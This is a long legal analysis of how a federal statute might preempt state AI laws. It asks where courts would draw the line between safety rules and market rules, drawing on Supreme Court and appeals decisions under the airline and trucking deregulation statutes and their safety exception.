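# Where the line falls between AI safety regulation and AI market regulation

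## What preemption is, and two opposite ways of dividing safety rules from market rules

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In the United States, Congress and the states can often regulate the same business, and when their rules conflict, the federal rule wins. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Preemption shapes most large industries. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists drugs, medical devices, banking, air transport, securities, car safety and tobacco. Congress usually leaves states part of a subject to regulate, and the boundary often runs between safety rules, which aim to prevent death, injury or physical damage, and market rules, which govern prices, services, entry and terms of business.

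As of December 2026, Congress has enacted no general preemption of state AI law. The main attempts to override state laws have been an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed in July. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. That matters because a president can announce policy and direct federal agencies but generally cannot displace state law by order, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The mood in Congress, meanwhile, has moved away from preemption. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which would override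 stronger state laws.

So any answer about which state AI laws a federal statute would remove is a prediction based on what courts have done in other industries. The laws at stake fall into four groups. Catastrophic-risk laws aim to prevent mass death, injury or very large damage from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols. Transparency mandates require someone to disclose a fact about an AI system or its use, as several states do for political advertisements made with AI. Bias rules target discrimination by automated systems. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required the developers who build such systems and the deployers who use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices. Consumer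 and child protection rules protect people who use AI products, such as Illinois's ban on AI in therapy.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Courts decide whether a federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law by looking for Congress's purpose, starting with the text of the statute. They recognize three forms of preemption.

Express preemption happens when Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from enforcing laws relating to airline "rates, routes, or services", and the Supreme Court later relied on those words to stop states from enforcing their guidelines for fare advertisements.

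Field preemption needs no such clause. It arises when federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state additions. In 2012 the Court found that federal statutes contained a full set of standards for registering foreign nationals, and it struck down Arizona's registration rule on that ground. Under that reasoning, a state law in an occupied field is preempted even if it agrees with federal law.

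Conflict preemption is the narrowest kind in principle. Federal law forbids makers of generic drugs to change the composition or the label that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2013, state injury law in effect required one manufacturer to add stronger warnings. The Court treated it as impossible for the company to obey both laws, even though it might have done so by taking the drug off the market, and the state duty gave way. Courts also find a conflict where a company could comply with both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. This second branch is looser, because a judge must first decide what Congress was trying to do. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected it as inconsistent with the Constitution.

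The forms can overlap. Adkins and colleagues warn that a preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, the courts' term for field and conflict preemption. A state AI law not covered by the wording of a future federal clause could still be preempted because it obstructed the rest of the statute.

### The police power and the presumption against preemption

States are in a strong position to regulate for safety because each has a police power, a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people that requires no specific grant. The federal government has no equivalent and must rely on a power listed in the Constitution, most often the power over interstate commerce. Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that most AI regulation falls comfortably within the states' authority, and that although federal law can preempt state law, the current absence of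 federal law cannot.

The Supreme Court developed a presumption against preemption out of respect for the states' historic police powers. Under a formula from 1947, a court should not read a federal statute to displace those powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress", so courts should resolve close cases in the state's favor.

The Court has called the presumption against preemption a cornerstone of the doctrine but has often ignored it. Adkins and colleagues cite seven decisions between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court found preemption without applying the presumption. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts disagreed about what that meant. By 2023, the federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had dropped the presumption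 in cases involving such clauses, while the Third Circuit kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated.

The split matters for AI because California is in the Ninth Circuit and Colorado is in the Tenth. Two of the states with the best-known AI laws would therefore probably have to defend them against an express federal clause without the presumption against preemption, and the dispute would be over the clause's wording. The presumption is still available where the federal side relies on implied preemption. For example, the FTC's proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A state could answer that Congress never showed a clear purpose to displace such laws.

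A state's claim to the presumption against preemption would also depend on the kind of law. States have long regulated consumer protection. Neither the states nor the federal government has more than a little history of regulating frontier model development, and a developer could argue that this work's links to national security make it a federal subject. The Court's response to such arguments has been mixed. In 2000 it refused to apply the presumption to state rules on maritime commerce, where the federal presence was long and significant, but in 2009 it applied the presumption to drug labels, which the federal government had regulated for more than a century.

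### Why Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate

Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. Lawyers call this limit the anticommandeering rule, and its leading modern statement is the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The case concerned a provision of a 1992 federal law that made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting but did not itself forbid anyone to run a betting business. New Jersey repealed part of its own ban to let casinos and racetracks take bets, and the sports leagues sued.

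The Court had already held that Congress may not make states regulate radioactive waste to federal standards, or make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Defenders of the betting statute argued that those laws commanded states to act, while the betting statute only told them what not to do, but the Court called the distinction empty.

The defenders also said the provision was ordinary preemption. The Court held that a preemption provision must meet two requirements. First, it must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power, since it only settles which law prevails when federal and state law conflict. Second, the provision must be best read as regulating private actors, by restricting them or giving them rights. The ban on state authorization did neither, because a person who opened a betting shop would not have violated it,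 and it gave nobody a right to open one. It could only be an order to the states, so it was void.

Wording does not decide the matter. Congress phrased the airline clause as a ban on state laws too, but the Supreme Court read it as giving airlines a right to do business subject only to federal constraints.

This limit became relevant to AI in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The provision included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that such a blanket exclusion strains the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal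 government. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, go further and read *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also regulates the private actors in it.

Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, disagrees, although he thinks a bare ban would be bad policy. He argues that Congress may create a right without building a regulatory scheme around it, and that a ban on state AI laws creates a right not to be subject to such laws. As a test, he imagines that Congress repeals the duties that a valid preemption statute places on companies. He thinks it would be odd if the repeal turned what remained into a command to the states.

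One objection to his view is that a freeze on new laws alone would leave people in different states with different freedoms, so that there would be no particular conduct that everyone had a federal right to engage in. Riggs replies that preemption clauses often work on laws, not on conduct. An airline that charged passengers different fares by race could probably still face liability under state law, despite the clause on rates, because a law against discrimination is not a law about fares. (The House text was less exposed to this objection anyway, since it covered existing laws as well as new ones.)

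A more serious worry is that nothing remains of *Murphy* if Congress can recast any order to a state as a private right. But some orders can't be recast this way, including the betting provision in *Murphy*. It stopped states from *lifting* a burden, and nobody can have a right against being given permission. A state AI law usually puts a burden on a company, and it makes sense to say the company has a right to be free of it.

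On balance, Riggs has the better reading, and a court would more likely than not uphold a bare ban, especially if Congress followed his advice to word it as an immunity for private persons. This conclusion deserves moderate confidence because no court has ruled on such a ban for AI, and the airline clause, the nearest precedent, operated alongside continuing federal regulation of aviation. It is much more certain that the objection would be much weaker if Congress attached real federal duties for developers to the preemption clause.

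### Two designs

If Congress validly preempts state law, what it leaves to the states depends on why it acted. Federal statutes follow two opposite designs.

When Congress deregulates an industry, it wants competition to set prices and services. It preempts state market rules so that states don't replace the federal controls it removed with their own, but it still lets states enforce safety rules, such as brake inspections. The 1994 trucking statute is the model. It preempts state laws related to a carrier's prices, routes and services, but includes a safety exception that preserves the states' safety authority over motor vehicles.

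A safety statute serves a different purpose. Congress wants one expert regulator, not each state, to decide how to control a hazard. The federal government therefore takes over safety, while states keep control of the economics. In the standard example, nuclear power, a state may decide whether a plant makes economic sense but may not set its own radiation standards.

| Design | Aim of Congress | State market rule | State safety rule |
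|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory statute (trucking) | Let competition set prices and services | Falls | Stands |
| Safety statute (nuclear power) | Put one regulator in charge of a hazard | Stands | Falls |

A state law therefore survives under a deregulatory statute if it counts as a safety rule, but the same classification can invalidate it under a safety statute. For example, a state might forbid the release of a frontier model until its developer has tested whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. If Congress had followed the trucking pattern, the state's lawyers would call this a safety rule, and the developer's lawyers would call it a barrier to entering the market. If Congress had followed the nuclear pattern, the developer would argue that the rule was only about safety, and the state would have to find an economic purpose for it, which would be difficult here.

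Congress need not choose either pattern. The 2025 moratorium drew no line between safety and market rules. Congress can also set a federal floor, which lets states demand more than the federal minimum, instead of a ceiling, which does not. This choice of design is easy to miss because supporters of preemption complain of burdens on business, as trucking companies once did, while some of the drafting focuses on something else. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, has a three-year preemption clause that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, focuses on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Many of those are safety laws, and a clause like that would not exempt them merely because they are called safety laws.

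## What counts as a market rule: the airline and trucking statutes

A deregulatory statute can preempt a state law only if the law is a market rule. Courts have defined market rules mostly in disputes over two nearly identical clauses, one for airlines and one for trucking. Both clauses cover much more than laws that set prices.

### Why Congress wrote the clauses

Before 1978, an airline needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, to cut its fares or start flying to a new city, as the Justice Department explains in *Arapahoe County Public Airport Auth. v. FAA*. Justice Antonin Scalia described the states' role in regulating airlines in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the leading Supreme Court case on the airline preemption clause. The federal aviation statute of 1958 did not expressly preempt state law, so states could regulate fares for flights within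 their borders and enforce their own laws against deceptive trade practices. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress chose "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" instead, and it added the preemption clause to protect that choice from the states.

Trucking deregulation took longer. Congress loosened federal controls in 1980, but state regulation continued to restrict competition, as the Supreme Court noted in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). In 1994 Congress preempted that regulation too. In the House debate, one speaker said the measure was expected to save consumers $3 billion to $8 billion a year (Congressional Record, 1994). The speaker said it preempted "State economic regulation" but let states continue to regulate "noneconomic aspects of the industry". According to FindLaw, the committee warned states in its report not to use the powers they kept as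 a guise for regulating prices, routes or services.

The airline clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Preemption of authority over prices, routes, and service*, bars states from enforcing a law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Congress passed the clause in 1978 and lightly reworded it in 1994. The trucking clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 14501*, uses the same wording for "any motor carrier" and adds "with respect to the transportation of property". The trucking statute also has a safety exception, but the airline clause has none for flights.

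Both clauses cover regulations and other provisions with "the force and effect of law", and courts have read that phrase to include common-law rules made by judges. The National Academies' *Preemption* cites a 2014 airline case in which the Supreme Court reasoned that such a rule could undermine deregulation as surely as a statute could.

### Fare advertisements and the reach of "related to"

In 1987 an association of state attorneys general adopted guidelines for airline advertising. The attorneys general said the guidelines created no new law and only explained how existing consumer-protection statutes applied to airfares. Print advertisements had to disclose restrictions in type of a minimum size, advertised fares had to include taxes and surcharges, and airlines could use the word "sale" only for a temporary and substantial reduction. Seven states warned the airlines to comply, and Texas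 gave several of them formal notice that it would sue, but those airlines sued first, in federal court.

The Supreme Court ruled for the airlines, five to three. It held that the clause preempts any state enforcement action "having a connection with, or reference to" rates, routes or services. The Court took this test from its cases on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 employee benefits law with a similarly worded preemption clause.

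Texas had argued that the clause stopped states only from actually setting fares. The Court answered that Congress would have written "regulate" if it had meant that, and that Congress had not adopted a Senate bill with the narrower word "determining". Texas also argued that a consumer-protection statute covering every kind of business was not a law about airlines. Scalia wrote that exempting such statutes would create an "utterly irrational loophole", because a state could damage deregulation as badly with a general statute as with a special one. Showing that its rules agreed with federal policy would not have helped Texas either.

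The guidelines referred to fares throughout, which was enough to decide the case, but the Court also explained how they would change fares. Once an airline has scheduled a flight, an extra passenger costs it very little, so it sells as many seats as it can at high fares, mainly to business travelers, and fills the rest with cheap seats that carry heavy restrictions. It has to advertise the cheap seats to fill them, and a long list of required disclosures won't fit in a small advertisement. The Court concluded that the guidelines would have a "significant impact" on fares, which means that a disclosure rule could count as a price rule.

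The Court said that some state laws affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" to be preempted, and it denied that its reasoning would lead to preemption of laws against gambling and prostitution as applied to airlines. It declined to say where the line fell. It also pointed out that airlines were still not free to lie, since the federal Department of Transportation could act against deceptive advertisements.

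### What the state demands and what the company promised

In 1988, American Airlines limited the seats and dates that members of its frequent flyer program could book with credits, including credits they had already earned. Members sued in Illinois for consumer fraud and breach of contract. The Illinois Supreme Court let both claims for damages proceed because it considered the program peripheral to running an airline.

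In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to sort an airline's business into essential and inessential parts. Customers exchanged frequent-flyer credits for tickets and upgrades, so the dispute was about both rates and services. Federal law preempted the claim under the Illinois fraud statute because that statute imposed the state's own standard on how airlines market themselves. The contract claim survived because American had written the terms itself, and a court that held it to them would not be enforcing a state "law" within the meaning of the preemption clause. The Court distinguished between "what the State dictates and what the airline itself undertakes". It added that markets need courts to enforce bargains, so contract suits served the purpose of deregulation.

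Lower courts have applied this distinction strictly. In the Seventh Circuit's *United Airlines, Inc. v. Mesa Airlines, Inc.* (2000), a regional airline accused United of using fraud to sell it aircraft and extend their contract. The court held the claim preempted, even though rules against fraud apply to everyone and look nothing like fare regulation, because the regional airline wanted damages under standards that came from outside the bargain. Judge Frank Easterbrook acknowledged that the Supreme Court had by then narrowed its reading of "relate to" for benefit plans, the field from which it had borrowed the airline test, but said that only the Supreme Court could make the same change for airlines. It did not do so in the next major case, eight years later.

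### Cigarettes and stranded passengers

Maine was trying to keep cigarettes away from children, whereas Texas and Illinois were protecting people's money. Maine's law required retailers that shipped tobacco to use a delivery service that checked that the recipient was the buyer and was old enough, collected a signature, and asked anyone under 27 for photo identification. It also presumed that a carrier knew a package contained tobacco if the label showed that it came from a licensed tobacco retailer, or if the sender was on the state's list of unlicensed retailers. In practice, carriers would have had to check every package.

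In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Ass'n* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the trucking clause preempted both Maine provisions. Maine was requiring a service that the market did not provide, and even if carriers already provided it, the law would "freeze into place" something they might later want to drop. The delivery rule was addressed to retailers, but it had the same effect on carriers. Maine's claim that compliance would cost little did not change the result, because if one state could demand its own checking system, others could too, and carriers would face a patchwork of requirements.

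Maine asked the Court to recognize an exception for public health. The statute already listed exceptions, including one for motor vehicle safety but none for public health. Justice Stephen Breyer also doubted that judges could limit such an exception. Many products carry some health risk, so a state could use the same justification to regulate routes or even rates.

Maine had a better argument from history, since Congress's main concern had been "economic" regulation, as the House speaker said in 1994. But Congress had considered putting the word "economic" in the clause and left it out. The Court found this unsurprising, because a state's economic and health motives are often hard to tell apart, and the parties still disputed Maine's.

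Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reluctantly agreed with the result. No comprehensive federal law stopped sellers from exploiting the underage market, and she doubted that the drafters of a trucking statute had foreseen that it would make cigarettes easier for minors to get. She asked Congress to fill the gap. Maine could still restrict tobacco in other ways. The federal government's lawyer suggested that the state could ban all tobacco sales except face-to-face ones, and the Court said that the federal statute would not preempt a general ban on smoking in public places, because such a ban affects truck drivers only as members of the public.

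Weeks later, an appeals court applied this reasoning to more basic needs. In the winter of 2006–2007, airlines had kept passengers on New York runways for hours, in some cases without food or water. New York passed a law requiring airlines to provide power for fresh air and lights, empty the toilet tanks, and supply food and drinking water as needed, once passengers had spent more than three hours on a plane awaiting takeoff. In *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* (2008), the Second Circuit held that federal law preempted all of these requirements.

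The dispute was partly about the word "service". Most appeals courts that had considered it read it to include things like boarding, baggage handling, food and drink. The Third and Ninth Circuits limited it to matters such as prices, schedules and destinations. The Second Circuit thought the Maine decision had ruled out this narrower reading, since checking a customer's age has nothing to do with schedules or destinations. New York argued that its law was a health and safety measure, but the court replied that onboard amenities relate to service "regardless of whether they are luxuries or necessities". It praised the law's goals but said that only the federal government could enact such a law.

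New York might have lost even with a stronger claim to be protecting safety. The court added, without deciding the point, that federal aviation law might separately preempt the requirements if they were safety standards, because several other circuits had held that federal rules occupied the whole field of air safety. A state airline rule can therefore be open to preemption both as a market rule under the 1978 clause and as a safety rule under the older aviation statute.

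### Where the clause stops

A dispute over a towed Honda set the outer limit of preemption. In February 2007, a New Hampshire landlord had Robert Pelkey's car removed from a parking lot after a snowstorm, while Pelkey was seriously ill in bed. His lawyer told the towing company that Pelkey wanted the car back, but the company put it up for auction anyway and, when no one bid, traded it to someone else. Pelkey sued under state consumer-protection and negligence law, and the company argued that federal law preempted his claims.

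In *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously let Pelkey's lawsuit proceed. Ginsburg wrote for the Court that the breadth of "related to" "does not mean the sky is the limit". The extra words in the trucking clause limit preemption to state laws that concern the transportation of property, and Pelkey's complaint was about what happened after the car had stopped moving. His complaint also did not concern a transportation service that the company offered its customers.

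The company also argued that federal law must preempt state rules on the disposal of stored cars, because Congress had listed the powers that states could keep and this was not one of them. The Court disagreed, because a state law needs an exception only if the federal statute would otherwise preempt it. The statute has no exception for zoning, for example, yet a city can still decide where a trucking company may put its depot. Maine's law did need an exception, because it told carriers how to deliver packages.

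The Court also objected that preemption would leave people like Pelkey with no remedy, a result it would not attribute to "a rational Congress". The justices had nonetheless accepted a gap in protection when they ruled against Maine. This is probably because such a gap can justify reading unclear statutory wording narrowly, but not exempting a state law that the wording plainly covers.

Most employment law also falls outside the clause. *After Montgomery* (Ehrlich 2026) cites decisions of the Third and Ninth Circuits that let workers bring employment claims against carriers, because such claims do not affect prices, routes or services in the way that triggers preemption. A rule about workers may raise a carrier's costs, but that alone does not make it a market rule.

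### A testing rule for AI models

Under the reasoning of these cases, a state AI law with a protective purpose can still be a market rule, because courts look at what it requires and how it affects the product. If Congress does not protect such laws in the statute, courts will not add that protection.

If Congress preempted state laws "related to the price, availability or features of an AI model" without exceptions, a state rule against releasing a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities would very probably be preempted. Such a rule refers to availability on its face, and it affects availability by keeping the model off the market until the tests are finished. A court would probably use the airline test, because the Supreme Court reasoned in the Maine case that when Congress repeats words with a settled judicial meaning, it generally intends to adopt that meaning.

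The state's best arguments have already lost in cases about other industries. It could argue that its rule exists to prevent deaths, but Maine's rule had a public health purpose and still needed a written exception. It could argue that developers remain free to release any model once they have tested it, but Texas also left airlines free to choose their fares. If it argued that careful developers already run these tests, the answer would be that the law would stop them from changing that practice. Maine also argued that because a state could ban tobacco shipments altogether, it could regulate them. The Court rejected this because the same logic would let states control routes and rates. A state that claimed the power to ban dangerous models outright would meet the same objection.

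A state rule redrafted as an order that hospitals buy only tested models would probably fail, just as Maine's instructions to retailers did. But if a developer promised in its contracts to test every model, customers could sue it for breach of contract, though probably not for consumer fraud based on the same promise. Ordinary zoning rules would still apply to data centers. The wording of the federal clause could matter more. If Congress limited it to state laws "with respect to the sale of models to the public", a state would have a good argument that it could still require tests of models that developers use only internally.

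This prediction is firm only if the clause mentions availability. If the clause covers only price, the state could argue that testing affects what customers pay too remotely to count, and the outcome would be much harder to predict. A written safety exception would help the state more than either argument, if the state could show that its testing rule was a safety rule.

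## What counts as a safety rule: the trucking safety exception in court

The trucking statute's fifteen-word safety exception says the preemption clause "shall not restrict the safety regulatory authority of a State with ...". Trucking companies, towns and crash victims have fought in court over almost every part of it, including whether a city counts as "a State", how a judge can recognize an economic rule presented as a safety rule, and how closely a rule must concern a vehicle.

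The same sentence of the statute also preserves states' power to restrict which highways trucks use, based on their size, weight or hazardous cargo, and to set minimum levels of insurance. Because Congress listed insurance separately, a state can't safely assume that the word "safety" covers it. If Congress copied only the safety wording into an AI statute, a state that wanted to require AI companies to insure themselves against accidents would have to argue that an insurance requirement is a safety rule.

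### Tow trucks and the "genuinely responsive" test

Columbus, Ohio, required tow-truck operators to hold a city license, pass inspections, carry insurance, keep records and equip their trucks as the city specified. A company called Ours Garage and a trade association sued. The lower courts blocked the rules because the preemption clause applies to a state or a "political subdivision of a State", such as a city, while the safety exception mentions only "a State". The federal appeals court inferred that Congress had deliberately left cities out of the exception because another layer of regulation would interfere with the free market Congress wanted.

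In *Columbus v. Ours Garage & Wrecker Service, Inc.* (2002), seven Supreme Court justices rejected this reading. Cities exercise whatever powers their state gives them, so a state that lets its cities write safety rules is using its own safety authority. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, would not assume that Congress meant to interfere with that choice unless Congress had clearly said so. Under the lower court's reading, a city could not have enforced even the safety rules that the state legislature wrote. Nor would that reading have guaranteed uniform rules, since a state could still pass a different rule for each of its cities. The Court also noted that Congress had separately allowed the Secretary of Transportation to void a state safety law that has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce.

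The Court said that the exception protects a local towing rule only if the rule is "genuinely responsive to safety concerns", but it did not decide whether Columbus's rules met that standard. The Eleventh Circuit repeated the limit a year later. Several other appeals courts apply it by asking whether legitimate safety concerns motivated the rule and whether the rule has a logical nexus, or connection, to safety.

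Motive decided a dispute in Woodbury, New York. The town's police rotated calls among towing companies on a list, and in 2003 the town limited the list to companies with a tow yard within a mile of the police station. Loyal Tire, whose yard was in a neighboring village, sued. In 2000 the company had towed the car in which a town board member's father had died, and the police chief had complained that it overcharged and insisted on cash. In 2002 several board members had said that only local businesses should get towing permits, and the chief had agreed that business should stay in the community. The town's lawyer advised the board that it could not limit licenses to companies with a yard in town, and then drafted the one-mile rule.

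In *Loyal Tire & Auto Center, Inc. v. Town of Woodbury* (2006), the Second Circuit held that federal law preempted the town's one-mile rule for towing. The town law's opening section mentioned public safety, but the police chief set out the reasons for the rule in a letter he wrote after Loyal Tire had sued, with "Defense Issues" in the subject line. One reason was that people collecting their cars could walk from the police station to the tow yard on sidewalks. Before the Columbus case, the court had asked only whether a towing rule was "reasonably related" to safety. It dropped that easier test here because a rule can be reasonably related to safety even if lawmakers were not responding to a safety concern.

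Courts ask for much less proof when they see no sign of a hidden motive. Dallas argued that its ordinance on towing companies' signs prevented violent confrontations between tow-truck drivers and the owners of towed cars, and reduced false reports of stolen cars, which wasted police time. The Fifth Circuit upheld the sign rules in 2006 without any studies or reports on the problem, partly because a city official testified from experience that the confrontations happened and that the signs had helped.

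### Delivery trucks in Vail

The most detailed recent application of the test concerns the Colorado resort town of Vail. In 2022 Vail barred most vehicles from its pedestrian malls but exempted "high-volume" carriers, which it defined as companies delivering goods other than food and drink to several recipients more than five days a week. In 2023 it removed the exemption. Companies such as FedEx and UPS then had to deliver on foot or hand their packages to 106 West Logistics, a town-approved contractor that used small motorized carts. A trucking trade association sued, and a district court temporarily blocked the 2023 change.

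In the Tenth Circuit's *Colorado Motor Carriers Association v. Town of Vail* (2025), two of the three judges ordered the lower court to lift that block. Because the case was at an early stage, they decided only that the town was likely to win. Vail did not deny that federal law would ordinarily preempt its rules, so the dispute was about the safety exception.

The truckers argued that the ordinance did not regulate "with respect to motor vehicles," because it depended on who owned a truck and not on what kind of truck it was. The majority found a sufficient connection to motor vehicles in the ordinance's text, which prohibited "vehicular traffic" in the malls and then listed exceptions.

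#### Evidence of motive

The ordinance mentioned "the safety of pedestrian traffic" as one of its aims. The court treated this as relevant but not decisive because the statement was brief, and relied more on the police chief's testimony. He said the town manager had put the police in charge of the delivery project because safety was the main concern. He also described a report that a pilot program restricting large trucks had made the malls safer. A UPS representative remembered the chief saying the same about safety during a walking tour, and the chief had emailed a FedEx employee that the goal was a safe environment for pedestrians. The court counted the email even though he sent it a few weeks after the town adopted the change.

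Some evidence suggested that safety was not the town's motive. Town leaders had discussed the plan at several meetings without mentioning safety, and had talked repeatedly about improving the "guest experience". The chief had also left safety out of a memo about ending the exemption. He explained that the town had worked on pedestrian safety for decades, so nobody needed to repeat it, and that "guest experience" meant pedestrians being and feeling safe. The majority accepted his explanation. It agreed that Vail surely had other goals, such as the appearance of the malls, but said that the town could have those goals and still be genuinely concerned about safety. The district court had also found a legitimate safety motive, even though it suggested that appearance was the town's chief concern. A safety purpose therefore need not be a law's only purpose, or perhaps even its main one.

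#### Deference and pretext

The judges disagreed about the connection between the ordinance and safety. The district court had pointed out that garbage trucks, armored money trucks and public buses could still enter the malls, and that there was no evidence that high-volume carriers had injured a pedestrian there. The majority thought the district court had substituted its own views for the town's. High-volume carriers had been bringing two to six large box trucks into the malls every day. In the majority's view, Vail could reasonably remove those trucks, because it had an alternative to them, and tolerate other large vehicles for now.

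The town also did not need to wait for a serious accident. Officials testified that the malls had no ordinary traffic controls, that pedestrians there paid little attention to vehicles, and that a delivery truck had once sideswiped a pedestrian. Cart drivers sat at eye level with pedestrians and could see them well. The judges compared the malls to an airport terminal, where a small cart seems normal but a box truck would be dangerous.

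The majority said it would defer less and demand a stronger connection to safety if the safety reasons looked like a pretext for another aim. It gave two warning signs: an economic regulation presented as a safety measure, and burdensome safety rules that single out particular carriers, as in Woodbury. The truckers said that Vail had given one contractor a monopoly, which sounds like economic regulation. The court replied that the evidence showed the town used a single contractor to get smaller vehicles into the malls, so it saw no likely pretext and deferred to the town.

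Judge Phillips dissented. He accepted the two-question test and the finding of a safety motive, but he saw no logical connection between the ordinance and safety. It did not limit the size or number of delivery trucks. If FedEx and the contractor sent identical trucks, only the contractor's could enter. The majority answered that the contractor had agreed to use only small carts, but Phillips noted that the town could change this contract the next day. His criticism is strong because the ordinance did not include the feature that made the scheme safer. A legislature that wants to avoid this dispute should write the safety requirement into the law.

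The truckers also argued that the "genuinely responsive" test had lost its authority because the Supreme Court had since rejected two ideas behind the Columbus decision: the presumption against preemption, and the view that the trucking clause reaches only economic rules. The Tenth Circuit kept the test because the Columbus decision had not expressly tied the phrase to either idea and only the Supreme Court could overrule that decision. The question about motive may be the more vulnerable of the test's two questions, since three justices doubted in a 2019 uranium case that courts should investigate legislators' motives. Federal courts in Colorado must still apply the test, and they would probably start from it if a future AI statute had a similar exception.

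### How closely a rule must concern vehicles

A rule can have an honest protective purpose and still fall outside the safety exception because it doesn't concern motor vehicle safety. Puerto Rico barred air carriers from delivering packages unless the recipient had paid an excise tax or the carrier had paid it in advance. Related laws required carriers to keep records for the Treasury Department, pay license fees, submit their corporate officers' criminal records and post a bond to cover penalties. UPS won an injunction, and Puerto Rico tried to save several of these laws under an exception for air carriers that has the same motor vehicle safety wording as the trucking statute.

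Puerto Rico's treasury secretary argued that the exception preserved state authority over safety in general, and that these laws served safety because they kept carriers from committing or assisting crimes. In *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. Flores-Galarza* (2004), the First Circuit answered that the exception addresses the regulation of motor vehicles. None of the duties concerned the safety of delivery trucks, so federal law preempted them. Maine's tobacco law failed because Congress wrote no exception for public health, and Puerto Rico's argument would in effect have added one for crime prevention.

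The Supreme Court explained the words "with respect to motor vehicles" more fully in *Montgomery* in 2026. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which he had stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The other driver worked for a trucking company, Caribe Transport II. The shipment had been arranged by C.H. Robinson, a broker that finds trucking companies for sellers of goods. About 28,000 brokers arrange transport for roughly a third of American freight.

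Montgomery sued C.H. Robinson, among others, for negligent hiring. Federal regulators had given Caribe only a "conditional" safety rating. According to his complaint, they had found problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate, so C.H. Robinson should have known that hiring Caribe was likely to lead to a crash. The lower courts held that federal law preempted the claim and that the safety exception did not apply. The appeals courts that had ruled on the question were split two to two, counting the one in this case.

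On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Montgomery. Justice Amy Coney Barrett assumed, without deciding, that the preemption clause covered his claim, and turned to the safety exception. All parties agreed that a state's safety authority includes common-law duties. Negligent-hiring law imposes one such duty, to use reasonable care in hiring a contractor for work that could physically harm someone.

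The remaining question was whether the duty had the required link to motor vehicles. The statute doesn't define "with respect to", so Barrett used the dictionary meaning, "concerning" or "regarding", as the Court had in the towed Honda case. A duty to choose a trucking company carefully "concerns" motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods. It did not matter that the broker neither owned the truck nor employed the driver.

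C.H. Robinson, partly supported by the federal government, objected that on this reading the exception would leave nothing of the preemption clause. Barrett replied that many state laws about prices, routes and services are unrelated to safety, such as a limit on what a carrier may charge. The company also argued that a broad exception would make the separate power over routes and truck weights redundant. She thought some overlap was unavoidable because all these powers can involve safety, and noted that a weight limit can also protect the road surface.

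The broker's best argument came from a neighboring subsection, which bars states from regulating brokers' rates, routes and services for shipments within a single state and has no safety exception. On Montgomery's reading, states could hold brokers liable over shipments that cross state lines but not over local ones, although states usually have more control over local business. Barrett admitted that she could not see why Congress had done this, but she wrote that it was better "to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute." She thought it would be even odder to say that hiring an unsafe trucking company had nothing to do with motor vehicle safety.

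Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case was close. He called "with respect to" a "somewhat elastic phrase" whose breadth depends on context, and he found evidence on both sides. The neighboring subsection favored the brokers, as did the federal rule requiring trucking companies to carry insurance, because Congress would presumably have required brokers to carry it too if it had expected crash victims to sue them.

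Two other points persuaded Kavanaugh to side with Montgomery. Congress had deregulated the economics of trucking but left most safety regulation in place, including injury suits against trucking companies, so he doubted that it had quietly exempted brokers. Federal law also did little to make brokers choose safe carriers. He did not believe that Congress had used such indirect wording to let brokers operate in a "black hole" with no meaningful safety regulation, in an industry whose accidents killed about 5,000 people in 2022. He took the costs seriously. Brokers who act reasonably should be able to defend themselves, he wrote, but lawsuits and insurance are expensive even for companies that win, and consumers will pay part of the bill.

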